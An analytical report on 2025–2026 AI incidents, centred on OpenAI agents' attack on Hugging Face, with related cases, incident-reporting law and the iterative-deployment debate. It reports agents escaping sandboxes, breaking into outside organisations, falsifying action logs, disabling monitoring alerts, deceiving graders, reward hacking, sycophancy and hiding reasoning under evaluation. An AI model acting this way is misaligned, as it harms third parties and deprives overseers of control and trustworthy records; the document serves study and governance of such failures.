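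The remaining changes concern training. OpenAI is teaching agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It is also scoring how an agent completes a task, not just whether it succeeds. These measures address the causes more directly than another repair to a sandbox would. But OpenAI concedes that it is hard to ensure every task in a very large training run has an honest solution, so some agents will still face impossible tasks. Only experience with later models will show whether they behave better in those cases.

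### What the outside inquiry could establish

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied the computing credits. OpenAI twice invited the team back to examine more data, and the team eventually had about 1,300 trajectories that included raw chains of thought. These gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of what the agents did and why.

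OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the trajectories coming from 7 July or later. This scope excluded the events of May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt the company had given the agents. METR described the instructions in general terms.

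The records were also imperfect. In about 7% of the trajectories, agents falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsifications METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two organisations may have been describing different attempts or different logs. METR's data also lacked just under 10% of the agents' message board activity, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it.

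Many trajectories were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for three people to read in six days, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model's errors included overlooking a large amount of data in an early draft and inventing differences between two datasets. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but was not confident that its staff would have noticed.

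Thousands of messages show that agents communicated and organised an attack, and Hugging Face's own records confirm the intrusion. These central findings require little interpretation and are more secure than estimates of motive. The public still has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and the decisions to continue, although state investigators have started to demand documents.

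## Other failures found before and after release

Five other cases from 2025 and 2026 help show whether missed warnings like those before the Hugging Face breach were limited to one company and one kind of test, though most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

| Case | What failed | What revealed it | How long it ran | Harm | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Training made the model flatter its users | User feedback after release | About five days | Bad encouragement for an unknown number of people | Tests for flattery; bad behaviour can block a launch |
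| Claude's answers, August–September 2025 | Three faults in the systems that run the models | Users' complaints | About six weeks | Worse answers | More sensitive tests, run on live systems |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | The agent got around its sandbox and other controls | Monitored use inside the company | OpenAI gives no dates | An unauthorised public post | New tests, more training, a monitor that can pause work |
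| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Supposedly sealed environments had internet access | Searches of old records | Up to seven months | Break-ins at outside organisations | Isolation checks, live monitoring, explicit limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model deceived people and exceeded its tasks | Tests before release | Never released | None known | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

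On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

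The update passed its automated tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results and released the update.

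The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because, like the training, it relied partly on users' approval, and people who enjoy flattery will approve of it as readily in a test as in the training data. The expert testers were less precise, but they were judging something other than users' approval, so their doubts deserved more weight.

OpenAI saw that something was wrong after only two days of use. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this fast because it ran the model on its own systems and still had the old version. Restoring that version could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had followed it.

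A test for sycophancy could have caught this failure before release, and OpenAI has since added one. OpenAI learned from real use how much the failure mattered, because it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

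- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
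- In late August, engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had repaired the fault behind it. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which sometimes made a model overlook the likeliest next word.

Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

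Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of wrongly routed questions would also be hard to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and wrong routing halves its chance of success on a question. If 0.8% of questions are wrongly routed, the score falls by 0.32 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the fall. The test would need about 62,000 questions for the fall to equal two standard errors. At the 16% peak, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which even the 1,000-question test would probably reveal.

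Even a very large test would have missed the routing fault unless its questions passed through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. These tests can use artificial requests, so they can find this kind of fault before it affects customers.

Poor answers are less serious than an agent breaking into a company, but a safety monitor on the same servers could deteriorate in the same way. Its miss rate would then rise even though nobody had changed the model.

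Anthropic fixed most of the faults by mid-September 2025, and its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described a new wave of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The causes may have been different, but customers had again noticed a decline before Anthropic acknowledged it, and their complaints had again gone on for some time before it published an explanation.

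### The internal model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's tests had also missed the misconduct of its long-running model, which the company paused after limited internal use. In the best-known episode, according to OpenAI, the agent spent an hour looking for a way past its sandbox before making its unauthorised public post, so a ten-minute test would not have recorded the breach.

A longer test with the right obstacles could have revealed this tendency, but OpenAI built such tests only after seeing what the agent did in use. Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports the claim that operation reveals unforeseen failures. The deployment's limited scale helped keep the harm small.

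The evidence that the new safeguards work is weaker. OpenAI could not reconstruct the earlier situations exactly for its replay test, and the model does not behave the same way every time. One of the actions the safeguards missed was a command that would have stopped every program the agent had permission to stop on that machine. It did nothing because it timed out. OpenAI rated this low severity, but the same command could be serious if it succeeded on a machine doing important work.

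Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that it had not explained why its earlier monitoring caught the misconduct only after the fact. Mowshowitz also argued that most of the new safeguards catch attempts to break rules but do not remove the tendency to try. The exception was the training to retain instructions, but Mowshowitz doubted that forgetfulness was the main cause. In one episode that supports this doubt, a security check blocked the agent from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and the agent worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

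OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the day after it discovered the Hugging Face breach. By then, it had given the long-running model a monitor that could interrupt it, but it had not yet applied that lesson to its hacking tests, where agents had been running without such a monitor.

### Break-ins discovered in old records

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. Within two days, staff had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

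Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. In the most serious incident, the agents took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an agent published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour.

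Checking the environments' connections before each test would have been enough to prevent this, without a more sophisticated test of the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reads a random 5% of its transcripts, it has a 5% chance of seeing an incident confined to one run, as two of these were, and about a 19% chance of seeing the one that involved four runs.

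Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the first search had overlooked. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

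Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%, even if undiscovered incidents are no harder to find than the known ones. Anthropic knew about all four before it began the wider search, so they were not a blind test of the search method.

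In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it had also identified two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real. The newest of the three models in the July report stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from so few cases.

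The company now blocks suspicious actions as they happen and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to verify isolation, confirm that tasks are solvable and state what is out of bounds. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access can be false.

Google disclosed similar incidents in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini had broken into three companies during testing. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse, but that did not mean its tests were safe.

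### Stopping a model before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also criticised it for not checking back for further directions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

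When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not automatically stop a launch. After withdrawing that update, it promised to treat deception and other bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. By the time it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. The decision on GPT-6.1 suggests that these rules can override a commercial plan, although the events of July had given the company another strong reason to be cautious.

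Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, especially if models recognise tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Suppose half of all candidate models would deceive people in real use, and that 60% of those models and 5% of the rest fail a test. A model that fails would then have a 92% chance of being deceptive, and one that passes would still have a 30% chance.

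Developers can also catch failures during training, when they are easier to correct. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had encouraged this reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some flawed tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

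Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The model had misbehaved less before this training, which is good evidence that the tasks contributed. Correcting such tasks could therefore prevent misconduct that a monitor would otherwise have to catch.

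### Why published cases are a biased sample

People outside these companies know about the five cases only because somebody noticed each failure and somebody disclosed it, so published cases cannot show how often failures go unnoticed. Suppose developers have 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones, notice 90 of the obvious and 10 of the subtle ones, and disclose half of what they notice. The public would learn of 45 obvious failures and 5 subtle ones, and might conclude that subtle failures are rare. Incident databases that rely on such disclosures have the same bias.

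Published cases also make detection look faster than it is, because a failure that nobody has found yet has no detection time. At the end of July 2026, the oldest known break-in from Anthropic's tests had gone undetected for about three months, but a few weeks later the oldest known case was one that had gone undetected for about seven months.

Mowshowitz points out that many of the known sandbox escapes were discovered because the models were trying to report that they had finished their work. An agent with a reason to stay hidden would not do this. Companies may also have reasons not to disclose failures. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that efforts at transparency will be unreliable without common standards for AI incidents. Disclosure can also reveal failures elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered break-ins at organisations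 that were unaware of them.

Selection can also make testing before release look less useful than it is, because when a test catches a failure early, the developer can correct or abandon the model without telling anyone. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until after The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Anthropic described its February training problem six months later, in an article prompted by the break-ins. Other developers may have stopped dangerous models that the public has never heard of.

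## Reporting, investigating and correcting AI incidents

The public learned of most of these failures because the companies responsible chose to describe them. For a failure to help prevent others, someone has to detect it, keep the records, report it, find its cause, correct it, check the correction and tell other developers. The events of 2026 exposed weaknesses at every step.

### Detection and records

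A company that finds an AI agent in its systems often cannot tell whose agent it is. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, but OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI in September to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

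Agents may also interfere with detection. METR's review of early 2026 found no agents that had taken effective steps to disable a monitor. By October, OpenAI had reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to a legal complaint that Boone (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That same month, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

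Someone who investigates an incident needs more than a description of the damage. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds of record:

- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the chain of thought.
- System documentation identifies the exact model version and what the developer had recently changed.
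- Tool records show which programs and accounts the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and what errors occurred.

They suggest putting the less sensitive parts in the initial report and keeping the rest for investigators.

Developers don't always keep such records for long. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. The oldest known break-in from Anthropic's hacking tests came to light after about seven months, and staff could reconstruct it because the company still had the test transcripts. If the same thing had happened unnoticed in a customer's session, a 30-day limit would have deleted the evidence about six months before the break-in was discovered. Ezell and colleagues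 recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

### What incident databases count

Two public collections record AI incidents from many companies. The AI Incident Database groups press reports and similar documents under numbered incidents, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Its founder argues that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no collective memory of them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the other, a monitor that also draws on news articles. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident.

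The AI Incident Database covers much more than failures of advanced agents. In September 2026, it added entries on an AI scribe that put a false claim of drug use in a patient's medical record, and on two police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track women they knew. A local station had reported one officer's arrest in October 2022, almost four years earlier. A high number of new entries in a month therefore does not necessarily mean that AI caused more harm that month.

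OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) shows how the other collection works. It covers the break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which affected at least four outside organisations. An AI system wrote the summary, and the explanation of the entry's label begins by describing the news article. Such an entry is useful for learning that an event was reported, but nobody has investigated the event to produce it.

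Neither collection can give the rate of failures per task, because both lack a measure of total use and the press covers only some failures. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and fail seriously 20 times per million, which makes 200 failures. The next year they carry out 100 million tasks and fail 10 times per million, which makes 1,000. If the press reports 5% of failures each year, the database gains 10 entries and then 50, although the risk per task has halved. If journalists lose interest and report only 1% in the second year, the database gains 10 entries both years, although failures have risen fivefold.

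Press reports also rarely identify causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could put both in the same category, but the faults need different repairs. Such databases are more useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened, which can prompt a developer to search its own logs for it.

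### What the law requires developers to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents can reveal information that no newspaper has. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these providers on 2 August 2026.

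| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model | In the 2025 bill, events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |
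| Near misses | Mostly excluded | Included in the 2025 bill | No general duty |
| Tests and internal use | Safety evaluations excluded | The 2025 bill covered the "escape" of a model | Disputed |
| Who can investigate | No compulsory outside audit; the attorney general can use other laws | A new state agency, DIGIT | The Commission, which can appoint independent experts |
| July 2026 | Officials said the threshold was not met | Not yet in force | OpenAI notified the authorities |

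California officials did not think the state's AI law applied to the Hugging Face attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents had tried to deceive the program that scored them, but the provision on deceptive behaviour applies only outside an evaluation. When an incident must be reported, the report goes to the state and not to the public.

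The law's history explains part of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the July attack. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

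New York's 2025 bill was broader. It required a report when an event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesperson for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The July attack would probably have been reportable under that wording, because agents escaped and acted in ways nobody had asked for. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law, so the broader test may not have survived.

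These laws also put the duty mainly on developers, who receive no records when other people download a model and run it themselves. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and operate agents. They also object to defining the most advanced models by the money and computing power spent on training, since that leaves out how much autonomy an agent has and which tools it can use. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

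OpenAI did notify the authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with competitors. Other companies can therefore remain exposed to the same failure even after a developer notifies the authorities.

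### Finding the cause

The right correction depends on why an agent misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them might be enough. A model that deliberately removed its monitor would get around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

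Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning method, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or carrying it out. Ezell and colleagues use this last category to describe behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks like a person.

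In the July attack, the system factors included training that had accidentally rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The contextual factors included tasks with no honest solution and a service shared by all the agents. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway, so their error was in decision rather than understanding. Clearer instructions alone would therefore be a weak remedy. An investigator can use the framework to form hypotheses like this one, but still has to test them.

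Public information is seldom enough to explain an AI incident. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract private data by sending a malicious email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public accounts whether the model had mistaken the email's instructions for a user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They also could not judge how much risk remained after the fix. To answer these questions, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed.

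METR set out in July 2026 what outside investigators would need after a serious incident. As The Decoder summarises it, they should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

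For a deeper inquiry, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which a developer trains a model without some of the original data and checks whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's experiment with tasks that allowed cheating did the reverse, adding the suspect data. With this access, investigators could examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct, whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned corrections address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish the basic facts.

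METR's own inquiry in August fell well short of this because its visit was short and its scope narrow. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also points out that METR stood by its main conclusions but acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations had influenced its drafting and redactions. Even honest investigators have this problem if they need a company's invitation.

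Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records with little success by September, and TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes a Senate inquiry that began that month. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law that would require independent verification. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, but they could withdraw it more easily than if the law required it.

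### Correcting, checking and sharing

A repair can address the fault that caused the alarm but leave the cause of the misconduct in place, as happened in July when OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had compromised. Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, until those decisions became a reason to accept the next problem.

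Singh proposes separating the repair from the decision to restart. A safety team would assess evidence from research and security staff, and could keep work paused even after engineers had fixed the service. The company would record its reasons for later review. The leaders of the repair had not heard about the message board in early July, so this arrangement would have helped then only if the safety team had. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop an evaluation and who can authorise a restart.

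A correction also needs a suitable test. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the model version and settings from the incident so that investigators can rerun that version. If the old version misbehaves again and the repaired one does not, the repair probably worked for that situation, but new situations need their own tests.

A company's correction protects only that company unless others hear about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members could share information about exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that breaks a rule during a company's own test fits these categories only loosely. It is unclear how much the companies use the agreement. Anthropic searched its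 old tests for break-ins only after OpenAI had publicly announced the Hugging Face attack.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief asks lawmakers to make seven changes:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
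5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

The first two would have made the warnings of June 2026 reportable, but the deadline would also have mattered. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced misconduct to the hacking test. A 15-day deadline would have let the company wait until 12 July, the day after the main intrusion began. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June. Officials would then have had eleven days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the test. They can do this only if they have technical staff and the authority to act.

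Near-miss reporting could also produce more reports than an agency can read. OpenAI's internal monitor alone raised about 200 moderate alerts a month. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses combining thresholds for mandatory reporting with channels for voluntary reports. A regulator could, for instance, require a report whenever an agent leaves its sandbox or obtains credentials without permission, and make reporting voluntary for milder cases.

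Tracing agents would have the most immediate benefit for victims. If Hugging Face had known the agents were OpenAI's on the day it detected them, it could have asked OpenAI to shut them down. But an agent evading controls might remove or falsify a label, so a tracing system would need to rely on something the agent cannot change.

### Enforcement after July 2026

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than its AI law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Similar behaviour had appeared in May, which supports his view, but a court has yet to decide the case.

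Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about. The disclosed share of all incidents would be even lower if OpenAI had missed any.

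Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every proven violation. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The orders may therefore matter more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

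Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing the replies.

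The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers can itself lead to a fine. This gives companies some reason to comply with requests while the scope of the Act remains in dispute.

The dispute is about the Act's exemption for research. The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not put on the market or into service, according to MLex (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether it covers a supposedly sealed test that reaches real systems. Some lawyers think the exemption leaves the Commission without authority over either company's tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

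The companies can argue that they never intended to test anything outside a sandbox. That argument is weaker for the July agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than for the majority that ran on the research prototype. If the exemption covers the prototype, the EU has much the same gap as California, and companies will have the weakest duty to report incidents involving their least tested models.

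### Objections and safe harbours

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, since logs can contain customers' private messages, trade secrets and attack methods that others could copy. Ezell and colleagues would remove sensitive material from ordinary reports and give investigators controlled access to it, on the company's premises if necessary. The need for secrecy is therefore a poor reason not to tell a regulator, even though it is a good reason not to publish everything.

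Legal liability is harder to deal with. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its report that agents could disable monitoring and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Staff may also write less down, or avoid investigating a suspicious event, if they expect a prosecutor to read their notes. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

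Safe harbours are meant to change that incentive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it also suggests that developers pay a sum upfront and recover it gradually as they participate in good faith. Aviation's confidential reporting system shows that limited protection can bring in many reports. But that system mainly protects individual pilots and controllers who admit a mistake, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect a company whose mistake may have harmed others.

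A narrow version could stop a regulator from using the report as evidence for a fine. Courts could still use the original logs, and the victim could still sue. It could also exclude companies that report late, conceal relevant facts or carry on after a clear warning. This would give developers less protection than they might want, so some would still stay silent. GovAI recommends a pilot. Regulators could judge it by inspecting a sample of companies' logs and checking what share of the incidents in them had already been reported.

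## Does experience with weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's corrections will prevent serious harm only if they also work on later models, which will be more capable and will probably have more access. Supporters of iterative deployment expect enough of each lesson to carry over, while critics expect the lessons to stop working at the point when a failure would be irreversible.

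### The case for learning from one system at a time

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. Its statement of principles instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasons that if progress is gradual, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

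*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, defends a similar strategy for early AGI. It accepts that developers may be unable to solve alignment in advance and may build or even deploy a misaligned model. It therefore treats building and testing safeguards, or "bumpers", that let developers notice misalignment and change course as a top priority.

Both companies' reasoning depends on the premises that serious failures appear first in mild forms, that capability grows in steps small enough to learn from, and that a correction to one system still works on the next.

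### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", and later made the same argument in a book with Nate Soares. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) restates the argument for superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than humanity.

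According to one argument, there will eventually be enough capable AI to kill everyone if it turned against people, and a bad enough failure would then leave nobody to correct it. Everything developers know by that time will come from systems whose failures people survived, so the earlier tests will have differed from the real situation in the most important respect. Yudkowsky compares relying on such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a patient thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

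Three historical cases illustrate how preparation can fall short:

- In 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more corrections.
- NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likeliest cause was fuel and oxidiser that leaked during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions.
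- France built the Maginot Line using the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invasion long enough for them to move troops there, and disregarded war games that suggested otherwise. In 1940 the German army came through the forest too quickly.

Yudkowsky accepts that experiments are useful and thinks the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them. In the comments on the essay, a reader quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects developers to learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Another commenter concludes that the two sides disagree about how much experience will carry over, which the essay's analogies cannot settle.

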